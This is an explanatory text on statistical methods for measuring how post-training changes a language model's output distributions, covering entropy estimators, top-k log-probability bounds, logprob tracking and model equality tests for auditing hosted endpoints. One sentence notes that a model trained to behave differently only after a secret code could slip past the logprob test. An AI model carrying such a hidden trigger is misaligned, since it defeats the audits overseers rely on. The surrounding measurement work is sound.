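Arora and colleagues compared several estimators on word frequencies from five languages, drawing samples from distributions whose entropy they could compute exactly. At 1,000 words, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had the lowest error in every language. It is the Chao–Shen formula with Ĉ set to 1, and gives 1.406 nats for the pet example. It overestimated entropy in larger samples, where a Bayesian method by Nemenman and colleagues usually did best. All the other corrections had lower errors than the plug-in estimate at every sample size. The ranking may not carry over to next-token entropy, because a few tokens often hold most of the probability at one position, while a whole language has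 thousands of words in use.

Arora and colleagues also show how the bias can distort a difference between entropies. They repeated a study of whether the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives people use for them. The measure of association is one entropy minus another, so unequal biases in the two estimates distort it. For Italian, the normalised association was 20.0% with plug-in estimates and 11.4% with the Bayesian method. The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, but the plug-in method had made it look much stronger.

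### How many draws a position needs

A single entropy estimate from 20 draws is imprecise, whatever the formula. For the pet example, the standard error of the plug-in estimate is about 0.18 nats, roughly the difference between the plug-in and Chao–Shen results. Averaging over positions reduces this random error but not the bias. Over 100 similar positions, the standard error from the draws falls to 0.018 nats, but the plug-in estimate is still about 0.1 nats too low. Correcting the bias therefore matters most in studies with the smallest standard errors.

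The plug-in estimate from n draws also cannot exceed ln n, which is 3.00 nats for 20 draws and 4.61 for 100. At the start of a story, where hundreds of first words may be plausible, 20 draws may all differ, so we could conclude only that the entropy is high.

In the authorship test by Radvand and colleagues, 1,000 draws per position were usually enough. Llama 3 on Wikipedia passages was an exception. With a false-positive rate of at most 1%, the test detected 87% of the model's texts using exact probabilities, but only 2% using 10 draws, 22% using 100 and 50% using 1,000. For the same model on creative writing, it detected at least 99% at every sample size. These figures don't translate directly into errors in entropy, because the test also needs the probability of the token that appears in the text, and a small sample may not include that token. They do show that the number of draws a study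 needs depends on the material and on how small a difference it has to detect.

### Answers grouped by meaning

The same method also works for short answers, except that "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. Semantic entropy handles this by grouping responses that imply each other, then computing the entropy of the groups. The measurer can count the groups in the sample, but the total number the model could produce, called the semantic alphabet size, is unknown.

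McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, tested how well ten samples per question estimate this entropy. They sampled five tuned models, with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, on four question-answering datasets at T = 1. They compared the estimates with a reference computed from 100 samples weighted by the models' own response probabilities. The plug-in estimates from small samples were too low on average. On BioASQ, which contains biomedical questions, their mean squared error ranged from 1.64 to 2.04 across the models, a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4. The Chao–Shen estimator reduced the mean squared error to 0.96–1.31.

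McCabe and colleagues then proposed a hybrid, which had the lowest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ its mean squared error was between 0.69 and 0.83. The hybrid takes the larger of two estimates of alphabet size. The first is the Good–Turing estimate, k·n/(n − f₁), where k is the number of groups in the sample. Five groups in 20 responses, two of them with a single member, would give 5.6. The second comes from a graph linking each pair of responses by how strongly they imply each other. The hybrid then divides k by the larger estimate and uses the result as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula. Single tokens have no such graph, so for them the hybrid is the same as Chao–Shen.

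The improvement depends on correct grouping. If the grouping program treats two wordings of one answer as different, it creates extra groups and raises the entropy, and a correction for unseen groups can then push the estimate above the true value. McCabe and colleagues held the grouping fixed and did not test alternatives. Their reference is also only an estimate, since response probabilities don't remove the downward bias in small samples. They sampled only tuned models, so the errors for base models are unknown. Those errors are probably larger if base models give more varied answers, and ten uncorrected samples per question would then understate how much post-training had narrowed the answers.

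### Choosing positions

An entropy estimate describes one position, so what the study measures depends on which positions are chosen. The first token takes little compute to sample and needs no prefilling, but it often reflects presentation, such as whether the model opens with "Sure" or answers directly. A large change there may be weak evidence of change in the rest of the response.

Positions where the choice of token affects the outcome are more informative. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find these "forking tokens" and tested it on GPT-3.5. They generated one response to a question and recorded the likely alternatives at each token. For each alternative, they had the model complete the response many times from that point, and used a second model to extract the final answers. They looked for points where the distribution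 of answers shifted abruptly. For one question about an actor, most completions that started before the 34th token gave the correct answer, Robin Tunney, but most that started after it gave Mia Sara. Some forks were at obvious content words, and others were at punctuation marks, spaces or the choice between "that" and "who".

Next-token entropy doesn't show whether a position is a fork, where the choice of token affects the answer. A model may split its probability between "big" and "large" without any effect on its answer. Suppose instead that the two options at a fork have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and lead to answer A 90% and 20% of the time, respectively. The probability of A is then 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. If post-training raises the first option's probability to 0.8 and changes nothing else, the probability of A rises to 0.76.

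Bigelow and colleagues used token probabilities to choose the alternative tokens. Someone with access only to text can instead sample many responses to one prompt, find points where responses with the same opening diverge, and check whether their final answers differ too. This takes far more requests than measuring entropy at a random position, and the points that affect the final answer may differ between the two models.

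Some prompts have a known correct distribution. If a user asks for a random digit from 0 to 9, each digit should have a probability of 0.1, so the entropy should be ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Digits work better than numbers from 1 to 10, because "1" and "10" start with the same character. Suppose a tuned model gives 7 with probability 0.7 and three other digits with probability 0.1 each, for an entropy of 0.94 nats. Because the correct distribution is uniform, the shortfall of 1.36 nats is also the KL divergence from the model's distribution to the correct one. The measurer can therefore measure the tuned model's error without the base model, but needs the base model to tell whether post-training caused it. The base model may also give 7 too often, or may not treat the prompt as a request. A text it can continue, such as a table of random digits, would be a fairer test.

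When a prompt leaves two tokens nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. This makes such prompts useful for detecting that a model has changed, but a poor guide to the size of the change elsewhere.

### Changes where the base model was confident

Sampling only where the base model is uncertain can miss positions where post-training replaces one confident choice with another. It may still save samples, because entropy can't fall much where it is already near zero. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reinforcement learning makes such replacements, using models whose weights were available.

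Meng and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. One version was trained with DAPO, which has no penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the other with the more conservative SimpleRL. Both tuned versions generated solutions to competition math problems, and at every token the researchers compared the tuned model's next-token distribution with the base model's. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the KL divergences from each distribution to their midpoint and ranges from 0 to ln 2 (about 0.693).

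The divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for DAPO and more than 98% for SimpleRL, so a few randomly chosen positions could miss the change. If 2% of positions have changed, a random sample of 20 has a 67% chance of including none of them. It takes 149 positions to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

Under SimpleRL, divergence exceeded 0.1 mostly at positions where the base model had been uncertain, but under DAPO it also did so at many positions where the base model had been confident. Suppose the base model gives two tokens probabilities of (0.95, 0.05) and the tuned model gives them (0.10, 0.90). The total variation distance is 0.85, but a study limited to uncertain positions would skip this one because the base model's entropy is only 0.20 nats. Even if the position were included, measuring entropy there would show only a slight increase, to 0.33 nats.

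The changes were sparse but accounted for the improvement in math. Meng and colleagues let the base model write solutions but drew the next token from the SimpleRL model wherever the two distributions differed by more than a threshold. Changing an average of 38 tokens per response, under 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the SimpleRL model's level. In the reverse experiment, 29 tokens from the base model were enough to lower the SimpleRL model's accuracy to about the base model's. Reproducing DAPO's larger gain took about 280 tokens per response. A small average change across positions can therefore accompany a large change in accuracy.

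The average divergence was highest near the start of responses, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. So the first few tokens are a good place to look for a change, but multiplying the change there by the response's length would greatly overstate the total change.

These results come mainly from math problems and one kind of reinforcement learning. When Meng and colleagues applied supervised fine-tuning to the same base model, many more positions changed throughout the response, and the changes were more concentrated where the base model was uncertain. Since most tuned models go through supervised fine-tuning, the full change from base to tuned model is probably less sparse than the change from reinforcement learning alone. An outsider who doesn't know how a developer trained a model can't assume that uncertain positions will capture most of the change.

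It is safer to draw positions at random from both models' responses and to report deliberately chosen positions, such as first tokens and forks, separately. Meng and colleagues took positions only from the tuned model's responses, which tests the base model on text it might rarely write.

A study that selects positions by entropy should measure them with a new set of draws. Among many positions with noisy estimates, those with the highest estimated base-model entropy will include some that scored high by chance. Reusing the base model's selection draws and comparing them with new draws from the tuned model will therefore make entropy appear to fall, even if the two models are identical.

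### Equal entropy, different distributions

Entropy depends on the list of probabilities and not on which token has which probability. Suppose the base model gives four tokens probabilities of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the tuned model gives the same tokens (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4). Both have an entropy of 1.28 nats. Total variation is

½(0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3) = 0.4,

and the KL divergence from base to tuned is

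0.4 ln 4 + 0.3 ln 1.5 + 0.2 ln(2/3) + 0.1 ln(1/4) = 0.46 nats.

Tuning is unlikely to reverse the base model's token ranking exactly, so that its least likely token becomes the most likely, but partial reordering is common in Meng and colleagues' data. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the tuned model's most likely token differed from the base model's about 70% of the time, but it was usually among the base model's top three.

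A difference in entropy sets only a weak minimum for the distance. When the probabilities of two answers go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1), entropy falls by 0.37 nats and total variation is 0.4. Entropy also differs by 0.37 nats between (1, 0) and (0.88, 0.12), but total variation is 0.12, the smallest possible for that difference with two answers. Someone who knew only the change in entropy, and not the two entropies, could conclude only that the distance was at least 0.12.

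Keeping the token counts avoids this loss of information, because the same draws can be used to estimate both the entropies and the total variation. If 20 draws from the base model in the four-token example gave counts of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and 20 from the tuned model gave 2, 4, 6 and 8, the plug-in total variation would be 0.4. The same-model baseline for the base model is about 0.2 at this sample size, so the estimate is rough.

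## Lists of the most likely alternatives: dispersion, overlap and bounds on entropy

Estimating a next-token probability of 0.4 from sampled text with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,400 draws, but a top-k list gives the probability in one request, with only small random fluctuations. The listed log-probabilities are for T = 1, so the sampling temperature doesn't affect them.

A list leaves out almost the entire vocabulary, but it still limits the probabilities of the missing tokens. Those probabilities add up to one minus the sum of the listed ones, and no missing token can be more likely than the last token on the list. *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that two distributions that fit the same list can differ in total variation by at most the total missing probability. This limit averaged 0.176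 for 20-entry lists from a small Qwen3 model fine-tuned on school math. It assumes that the service returns true log-probabilities. If the service returned only logits, which show how the listed tokens compare with one another but not their share of the total probability, the limit would have averaged 0.908.

### Four measures of dispersion

Suppose that after the same text a base model returns the list (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), and its tuned version returns (0.9, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01) for the same five tokens in the same order. Four simple measures describe how spread out each list is:

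- The covered probability is the sum of the listed probabilities.
- The gap is the first probability minus the second.
- The count is the number of tokens above a chosen threshold. It is exact only if the threshold is at least as high as the last listed probability, because otherwise some unlisted tokens might exceed it too.
- The rescaled entropy is the entropy of the list after dividing every entry by the covered probability, so that the entries sum to one.

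| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Covered probability | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Gap between first and second | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Tokens above 0.1 | 2 | 1 |
| Rescaled entropy (nats) | 1.43 | 0.41 |

All four indicate that the tuned model's distribution is narrower. The covered probability and the rescaled entropy depend on the length of the list, which varies between providers, so the measurer should cut both models' lists to the same k.

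### Bounds on the full entropy

Let m be the missing probability, V the vocabulary size and H_list = −Σ p ln p, summed over the listed tokens without rescaling. The full entropy is H_list plus whatever the missing tokens contribute. That contribution is largest when they share m equally, which gives the upper bound

H_max = H_list + m ln[(V − k)/m].

The contribution is smallest when as few tokens as possible hold the missing probability. If m is no larger than the last listed probability, a single token can hold all of it, and the lower bound is

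H_min = H_list − m ln m.

For the base model's list, H_list is 1.379 nats and the missing probability m is 0.1. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the size used by Llama 3.2, there are 128,251 unlisted tokens, so the upper bound is 1.379 + 0.1 × ln(1,282,510) = 2.79 nats. The last listed probability is also 0.1, so one unlisted token could hold all the missing probability, and the lower bound is 1.379 + 0.1 × ln(10) = 1.61 nats. The same calculation for the tuned model gives a range of 0.46 to 0.58 nats. This range is entirely below the base model's, so post-training must have reduced the entropy at this position, by between 1.03 and 2.32 nats.

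If the missing probability m is larger than the last listed probability, it must be spread over more than one unlisted token. The lower bound on entropy then comes from giving unlisted tokens the last listed probability, one at a time, until m is used up. For example, the list (0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025) leaves 0.775 missing. At least 31 unlisted tokens must share this, so the entropy is at least 3.52 nats. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) and *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) instead treat everything unlisted as a single "other" token. This is simpler and still gives a valid lower bound, but in this example the bound would be only 0.85 nats.

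The distance between the bounds is at most m ln(V − k), which is proportional to the missing probability m. *HALT* (2026), which uses these lists to detect false statements by language models, reports that the top 20 tokens covered 95% to 99.7% of the probability across 12 models. With a vocabulary of 128,256, the entropy would be uncertain by at most 0.59 nats at 95% coverage and 0.04 nats at 99.7%. The average missing probability of 0.176 that Nie and colleagues found would allow up to about 2.1 nats, so the measurer should calculate m for each model and set of prompts.

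Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) spreads the missing probability over fewer tokens when the service samples only from a fixed number of top tokens. In the base model's example, a limit of 50 would leave 45 unlisted tokens and lower the upper bound from 2.79 to 1.99 nats. If the base model's weights are public, its full distribution may also help estimate the probabilities missing from the tuned model's lists. Nie and colleagues derive tighter limits by assuming that fine-tuning raised no unlisted token's logit by more than a fixed amount. The lists don't contain enough information to test this assumption, and in their experiments it failed after aggressive supervised fine-tuning.

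### When rescaling misleads

Rescaling never raises the entropy above its true value, because it moves probability from the unlisted tokens to the likelier ones on the list. In the example, the base model's rescaled entropy of 1.43 nats is below the lowest possible value of the full entropy, 1.61. The shortfall matters little when both lists cover nearly all the probability, and *HALT* justifies rescaling on this ground. It matters more when coverage differs, as it may between a base model that spreads its probability widely and a tuned model that concentrates it.

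Suppose the tuned model returns the probabilities (0.4, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and the base model returns a quarter of each, (0.1, 0.05, 0.025, 0.025, 0.025). The base model's full entropy is at least 3.52 nats, while the tuned model's is at most 2.79. Rescaling each list to sum to 1 hides this difference, because the two lists become identical, with an entropy of 1.43 nats.

Rescaling can even reverse the apparent direction of the change. If the base model's list were (0.2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), its rescaled entropy would be 0.99 nats, and tuning would seem to have raised it to 1.43. But the base model's full entropy would be at least 3.45 nats, so tuning must have lowered the full entropy by at least 0.67. Reporting the covered probability next to any rescaled entropy would expose both errors.

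### Bounds on the distance between the two models

Lists often determine total variation much more precisely than they determine entropy. In the first example, where the tuned model's list was (0.9, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01), the absolute differences over the five listed tokens add up to 0.91. The unlisted tokens have a total probability of 0.10 in the base model and 0.01 in the tuned one. They add 0.09 to the sum if every unlisted token is at least as likely under the base model as under the tuned one, and 0.11 if the two models put their unlisted probability on entirely different tokens. Total variation is half the sum, so it lies between 0.50 and 0.51.

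The range for total variation is narrow because the missing probability enters it directly, whereas in the entropy it is multiplied by a logarithm of up to about 11.8. A token that appears on only one list widens the range, because its probability under the other model could be anything from zero to that model's last listed value. The KL divergence from base to tuned has no finite upper bound here, because the tuned model might give almost no probability to the tokens that hold the base model's missing 0.10.

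### Overlap and base rank

Two further measures compare the tokens on the lists. Overlap is the number of tokens that the two top-k lists share, divided by k. Base rank is the position of the tuned model's first choice in the base model's list. Suppose the base model's top five are "dog", "cat", "rabbit", "hamster" and "fish", and the tuned model's are "cat", "dog", "fish", "rabbit" and "turtle". The lists share four tokens, so the overlap is 0.8, and "cat" has a base rank of 2. With k = 1 the overlap would be 0, and with k = 2 it would be 1.

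In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) introduced the base rank, which is the base model's ranking of the token the tuned model chose. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2-Chat answer 1,000 prompts with greedy decoding, then computed the base rank at each position. The base model ranked the chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The shifted tokens were often matters of style or safety, such as "However" and "cannot". Lin and colleagues concluded from these results that tuning mainly teaches the style of an assistant. The small share of shifted tokens is weak support for that, because replacing under 4% of tokens was enough to transfer a gain in math accuracy in *Sparse but Critical*.

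*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the same categories to newer training on reasoning and math problems. After supervised fine-tuning, 78.9% of positions were unshifted and 5.5% were shifted. After GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards responses for scoring above the average of a group, 95.1% were unshifted and 0.2% were shifted. The base model's three most likely tokens are enough to categorize a position, but the measurer needs them after every prefix of the tuned model's response.

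Ranks don't measure the size of a change. If two tokens' probabilities go from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.99, 0.01), the position counts as unshifted although total variation is 0.48. A change from (0.51, 0.49) to (0.49, 0.51) replaces the top-ranked token, but total variation is only 0.02.

The base model's list can also help identify positions to check. *Nudging* (2024) compared base and tuned models and found that the base model's first choice had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where tuning had changed the preferred token. Checking only these positions would miss the confident predictions that training such as DAPO often overrides.

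### Reordering or promoting tokens

A tuned model's new first choice may have been the base model's second choice, or a token to which the base model gave almost no probability. *Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) used overlap and base probabilities to distinguish these cases across three training methods, GRPO, RLSD and RLRT. The last two adjust GRPO by comparing the model's token probabilities with and without access to the answer or a correct solution. When a response is correct, RLSD gives more weight to tokens that this extra information makes more likely. RLRT, which the paper introduces, instead gives more weight to tokens that the information makes less likely.

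Each tuned model worked on 30 hard math problems, which the starting model had solved at most twice in eight attempts. The comparison covered positions where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tuned and starting models exceeded 0.1. At these positions, GRPO and RLSD mostly reordered the starting model's candidates, keeping about 80% of its top k for k of 3 or more. RLRT brought in new candidates, and overlap fell to about 50% at k = 20. Its top-ranked token was also one with a probability under 0.001 in the starting model more than ten times as often as with the other methods.

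The GRPO result agrees with earlier evidence from *Sparse but Critical*, where overlap at changed positions was usually above 80% under the conservative SimpleRL method and slightly lower under DAPO. Only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the base model, and almost none of SimpleRL's did.

Low overlap in a long list is weaker evidence than a new first choice. If the first token in a list of 20 has a probability of 0.99, the other 19 share less than 0.01, and replacing half of them would hardly affect the text. The base probabilities of the new first choices are therefore stronger evidence than the overlap that RLRT promotes new tokens, though the evidence comes from only 30 problems in one subject.

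Kim and colleagues had the models' weights, so they could compute every probability. An outsider with 20-entry lists could calculate the same overlaps but only approximate the divergence used to select positions. The outsider could confirm that a promoted token had a base probability under 0.001 only if the base model's list included the token, or if either the lowest listed probability or the total probability of unlisted tokens was below 0.001.

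### Random variation in served log-probabilities

The same request to an unchanged model can return slightly different log-probabilities each time. Computers round arithmetic results, so the answer depends on the order of operations, which in turn depends on which other requests the hardware is processing. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured this on four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters by running exam questions repeatedly, each time alongside other questions on the same processor. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. All four models showed similar variation.

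Comparisons of log-probabilities pick up more noise from unlikely tokens than comparisons of probabilities do. If the logit of a token with probability p rises by a small amount ε, its probability rises by about p(1 − p)ε and its log-probability by about (1 − p)ε. With ε = 0.02, a token at 0.5 gains 0.005 in probability and 0.010 in log-probability, while a token at 0.01 gains only 0.0002 in probability but 0.020 in log-probability. Overlap needs a same-model baseline too, because nearly tied tokens at the end of a list can swap in and out between requests.

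### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues designed a test, called logprob tracking, that finds changes in a served model despite this noise. It treats each list as a random sample and compares averages:

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" to both services, or to one service at two different times, and request one token of output with its top-k list. Repeat this N times for each.
2. Collect every token that appears on any of the lists. If a token is missing from a particular list, give it that list's lowest log-probability, since its true value can't be higher.
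3. Average each token's log-probability over the N lists from each service.
4. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token. The test statistic S is the mean of these differences over all the tokens.
5. Pool all 2N lists, split them at random into two groups of N and recompute S. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an S at least as large as the real one.

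For example, if three tokens average −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 at the first service and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.3 at the second, S is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3)/3 = 0.17. The random splits show how much the lists vary, and therefore whether that difference is significant. The method does not require a model of the noise.

To test the method, Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange. It contains 58 altered variants of each of five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, 290 in all. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one conversation per step. In others, they removed a fraction of the weights or added random noise to them. They compared logprob tracking with two methods that use only sampled output. One checks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other, Model Equality Testing, compares sampled responses statistically. Every test used ten samples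 per prompt from each version.

The table gives each method's AUC, the probability that its test statistic is higher for an altered model than for an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for sampling once an hour for a year at the GPT-4.1 prices the study used.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
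| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for logprob tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of logprob tracking over the algebra questions is its lower cost. But logprob tracking was much more sensitive to some changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of the weights had been removed, while the algebra questions needed about 6% and Model Equality Testing needed 50%. Longer prompts improved the AUC of logprob tracking by only about 0.01. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

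Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers hourly for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay fixed. No provider confirmed a specific change, though one said it made changes regularly. To avoid false alarms, the monitoring used a much stricter rule than the benchmark, flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. It therefore probably missed small updates.

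### Why detection does not measure behaviour

Logprob tracking can detect a single step of fine-tuning because averaging removes most of the noise. Suppose one step raises a token's log-probability by 0.01, and random variation has a standard deviation of 0.005. With ten requests to each version, the standard error of the difference is 0.0022, so the change is about 4.5 standard errors. If the token's probability was 0.4, it is now 0.404, so the token appears one more time in every 250 responses.

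A large S doesn't establish a large change in behaviour either, because S weights every token equally. A rise in a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.0003 adds as much to S as a rise from 0.3 to 0.9. At one monitored endpoint, the names of the listed tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in the tokeniser. The method also can't distinguish new weights from new hardware or software.

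The test covers only one position after one prompt that few users would send. A model trained to behave differently only after a secret code might barely change its response to "x". To estimate how far behaviour has moved, the measurer would need to collect lists from many realistic prompts and positions and weight tokens by probability, as total variation does.

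## Testing whether two sets of outputs come from one distribution

Without log-probabilities, the measurer has only a set of responses from each model. A two-sample test checks whether both sets could have come from the same output distribution. A base model and its tuned version almost certainly have different distributions, so the test result alone adds little. But the test statistics can serve as distances between the distributions, or as lower bounds on total variation. The tests can also show whether a service changed its model while the measurer was collecting samples.

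### The permutation test

Logprob tracking gets its p-value from a permutation test, which splits the pooled lists at random. The test works just as well on text, with any statistic that grows as the two sets become more different, such as the gap in how often an answer appears. If the two models have the same output distribution, the labels "base" and "tuned" on their responses are interchangeable. The measurer therefore shuffles the labels among the responses to each prompt and recomputes the statistic, doing this, say, 999 times. The p-value is the share of all 1,000 results (the 999 shuffled ones and the original) that are at least as large as the original.

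With very small samples, we can list every split. Suppose each model answers one question four times, and the base model says "Yes" three times while the tuned model never does, so their "Yes" rates differ by 0.75. There are 70 ways to divide the eight answers into two groups of four. Ten of them put all three "Yes" answers in the same group and so produce a gap this large, which makes the p-value 10/70, or 0.14. If the base model had said "Yes" all four times, only 2 of the 70 splits would match the observed gap, and the p-value would be 0.029.

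If the two distributions are identical, a p-value of 0.05 or less occurs at most 5% of the time, whatever the statistic or sample size. The choice of statistic affects the test's power, the probability of detecting a real difference. The 5% guarantee holds only if the responses are independent. If a service caches answers and reuses them across requests, the repeats can be mistaken for a difference between models.

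### Maximum mean discrepancy

Free text has no single answer to count. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of responses within each model with their similarity across the two models. In words, it is the average similarity of two base responses, plus the average similarity of two tuned responses, minus twice the average similarity of a base response and a tuned one. In symbols, with y and y′ drawn from the base distribution P and z and z′ from the tuned distribution Q,

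MMD(P, Q) = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)].

The function k, called the kernel, scores how similar two responses to the same prompt are, and the result is averaged over prompts. The sample estimate leaves out comparisons of a response with itself, so it averages zero when the two models are identical, whereas the plug-in estimate of total variation is still positive on average.

The kernel determines which differences count. Gao and colleagues compare three:

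- The exact-match kernel is 1 if two responses are identical and 0 otherwise.
- The position kernel is the share of positions at which two responses have the same token, after padding the shorter one.
- The substring kernel takes every sequence of tokens, multiplies the number of times it occurs in one response by the number of times it occurs in the other, and adds up the products.

Suppose the base model writes "red car" half the time and "blue boat" the other half, while the tuned model writes "red boat" half the time and "blue car" the other half. The two models never give the same response, so the total variation distance between their outputs is 1.

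| Kernel | Within base | Within tuned | Between models | MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Position | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Substring | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |

The position kernel gives an MMD of zero because both models write "red" as the first token in half their outputs and "car" as the second token in half. It compares only how often each token appears at each position, not how tokens combine. With either of the other kernels, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

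The position kernel nevertheless works best in small samples. Ten long responses from each model will probably contain no exact duplicates, within or between models, in which case the exact-match MMD is zero however different the models are. Matches at single positions are common, so ten responses are enough to estimate how often they occur. However, the position kernel is sensitive to alignment. If the tuned model adds "Sure" at the start of an otherwise unchanged response, every later token shifts by one position and most of the matches disappear.

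### How small a change the test detects

Gao and colleagues tested the method on five tuned models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used 25 prompts, each with an instruction to continue a 100-character Wikipedia passage in one of five languages. For each prompt, they sampled about 10 completions of 50 tokens from each version of a model, at temperature 1. The altered versions either had weights stored at lower numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, or added a watermark, a statistical pattern in word choice that identifies the text as machine-written. At the 5% level, the test with the position kernel had a median power of 77.4%. The other kernels and two classical tests of frequencies had lower power, which mostly fell further as completions grew longer.

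Results varied widely around the median. The test detected 8-bit weights 79% of the time in Llama 3 8B but only 8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, barely above its false alarm rate. The test also required more than the 10 responses per prompt. To get p-values, Gao and colleagues drew 1,000 further pairs of samples from the unaltered model and computed the MMD for each pair. The permutation test needs no extra samples, though it may have less power.

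They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct at a low learning rate, on either Wikipedia passages or computer code. After one pass through the data (42 steps), the test detected the change on Wikipedia prompts more than half the time. This held even for the model trained on code, which further suggests that full fine-tuning affects text far from the training data. Post-training a base model takes far more steps, so a test of whether the base and tuned models have the same output distribution would almost certainly find a difference.

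The same method can check hosted models. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues sampled 31 commercial endpoints serving four Llama models from nine providers, and compared their outputs with those from the weights Meta published. Because running a model at 16-bit precision is common, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than $1.

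A flag does not identify the cause. The test also easily detects differences in temperature, so a flagged endpoint might be running the right weights with the wrong settings. The chat template can matter too. The default Llama 3.1 template included the current date, but providers' reported token counts matched the Llama 3 template, so Gao and colleagues used that one for their reference samples.

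### Reading the discrepancy as a distance

The MMD also estimates how different two models are, so Gao and colleagues used it to compare 13 tuned models, with about 100 responses per prompt. They compared characters instead of tokens because the models have different tokenisers. Models from one family were usually closer to each other than to models of similar size from other families. In the audit, Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B had an MMD of 0.03 from the published weights, the same as between Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

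Reading the MMD as the size of a change has several problems. One is that the position version can be zero for two models that share no responses, as in the "red car" example.

The MMD is also on a squared scale. With the exact-match kernel, it equals Σ(P − Q)². If the probabilities of two answers go from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3), total variation is 0.2 and the MMD is 0.08. If they go to (0.9, 0.1), total variation doubles to 0.4, but the MMD quadruples to 0.32. The square root of the MMD obeys the triangle inequality, which means that a direct distance is never longer than a route through a third model. The MMD itself does not, although Gao and colleagues state that it does. In this example, going from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.1) through (0.7, 0.3) takes two steps of 0.08, which add up to 0.16, half the direct figure of 0.32.

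The MMD also shrinks as outputs become more varied. Suppose one model samples from a million equally likely responses and another from a million others. Total variation is 1, but the exact-match MMD is 0.000002, because even two responses from the same model rarely match. An MMD between two base models with varied outputs therefore isn't directly comparable to one between two tuned models whose outputs vary little.

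Finally, the MMD is only loosely related to performance. On a set of programming problems, the MMD between two models accounted for about 39% of the variation in their accuracy gap. Some pairs had a large MMD and almost no accuracy gap because both models failed nearly every problem, but in different ways. In one such pair, one model wrote incorrect code and the other wrote strings of exclamation marks.

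### Inputs with two nearly tied first tokens

A measurer can look for prompts whose outputs shift strongly when the model changes slightly, instead of collecting more text. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) do this in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* with a method called B3IT, which uses "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the response.

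If two tokens have logits that differ by g, and no other token is close, the first one has probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−g/T)).

Suppose a small update raises the first token's logit by 0.01. The table shows that token's probability before and after the update for two prompts, one where the two tokens had equal logits and one where the first token's logit was higher by 1.

| Temperature | Tied tokens | First token ahead by 1 |
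|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 → 0.5025 | 0.7311 → 0.7330 |
| 0.01 | 0.5000 → 0.7311 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5000 → 1.0000 | 1.0000 → 1.0000 |

The update barely changes either prompt's output at temperature T = 1. At T = 0.001, it shifts the border prompt's output from an even split to near certainty but has no visible effect on the other prompt's output.

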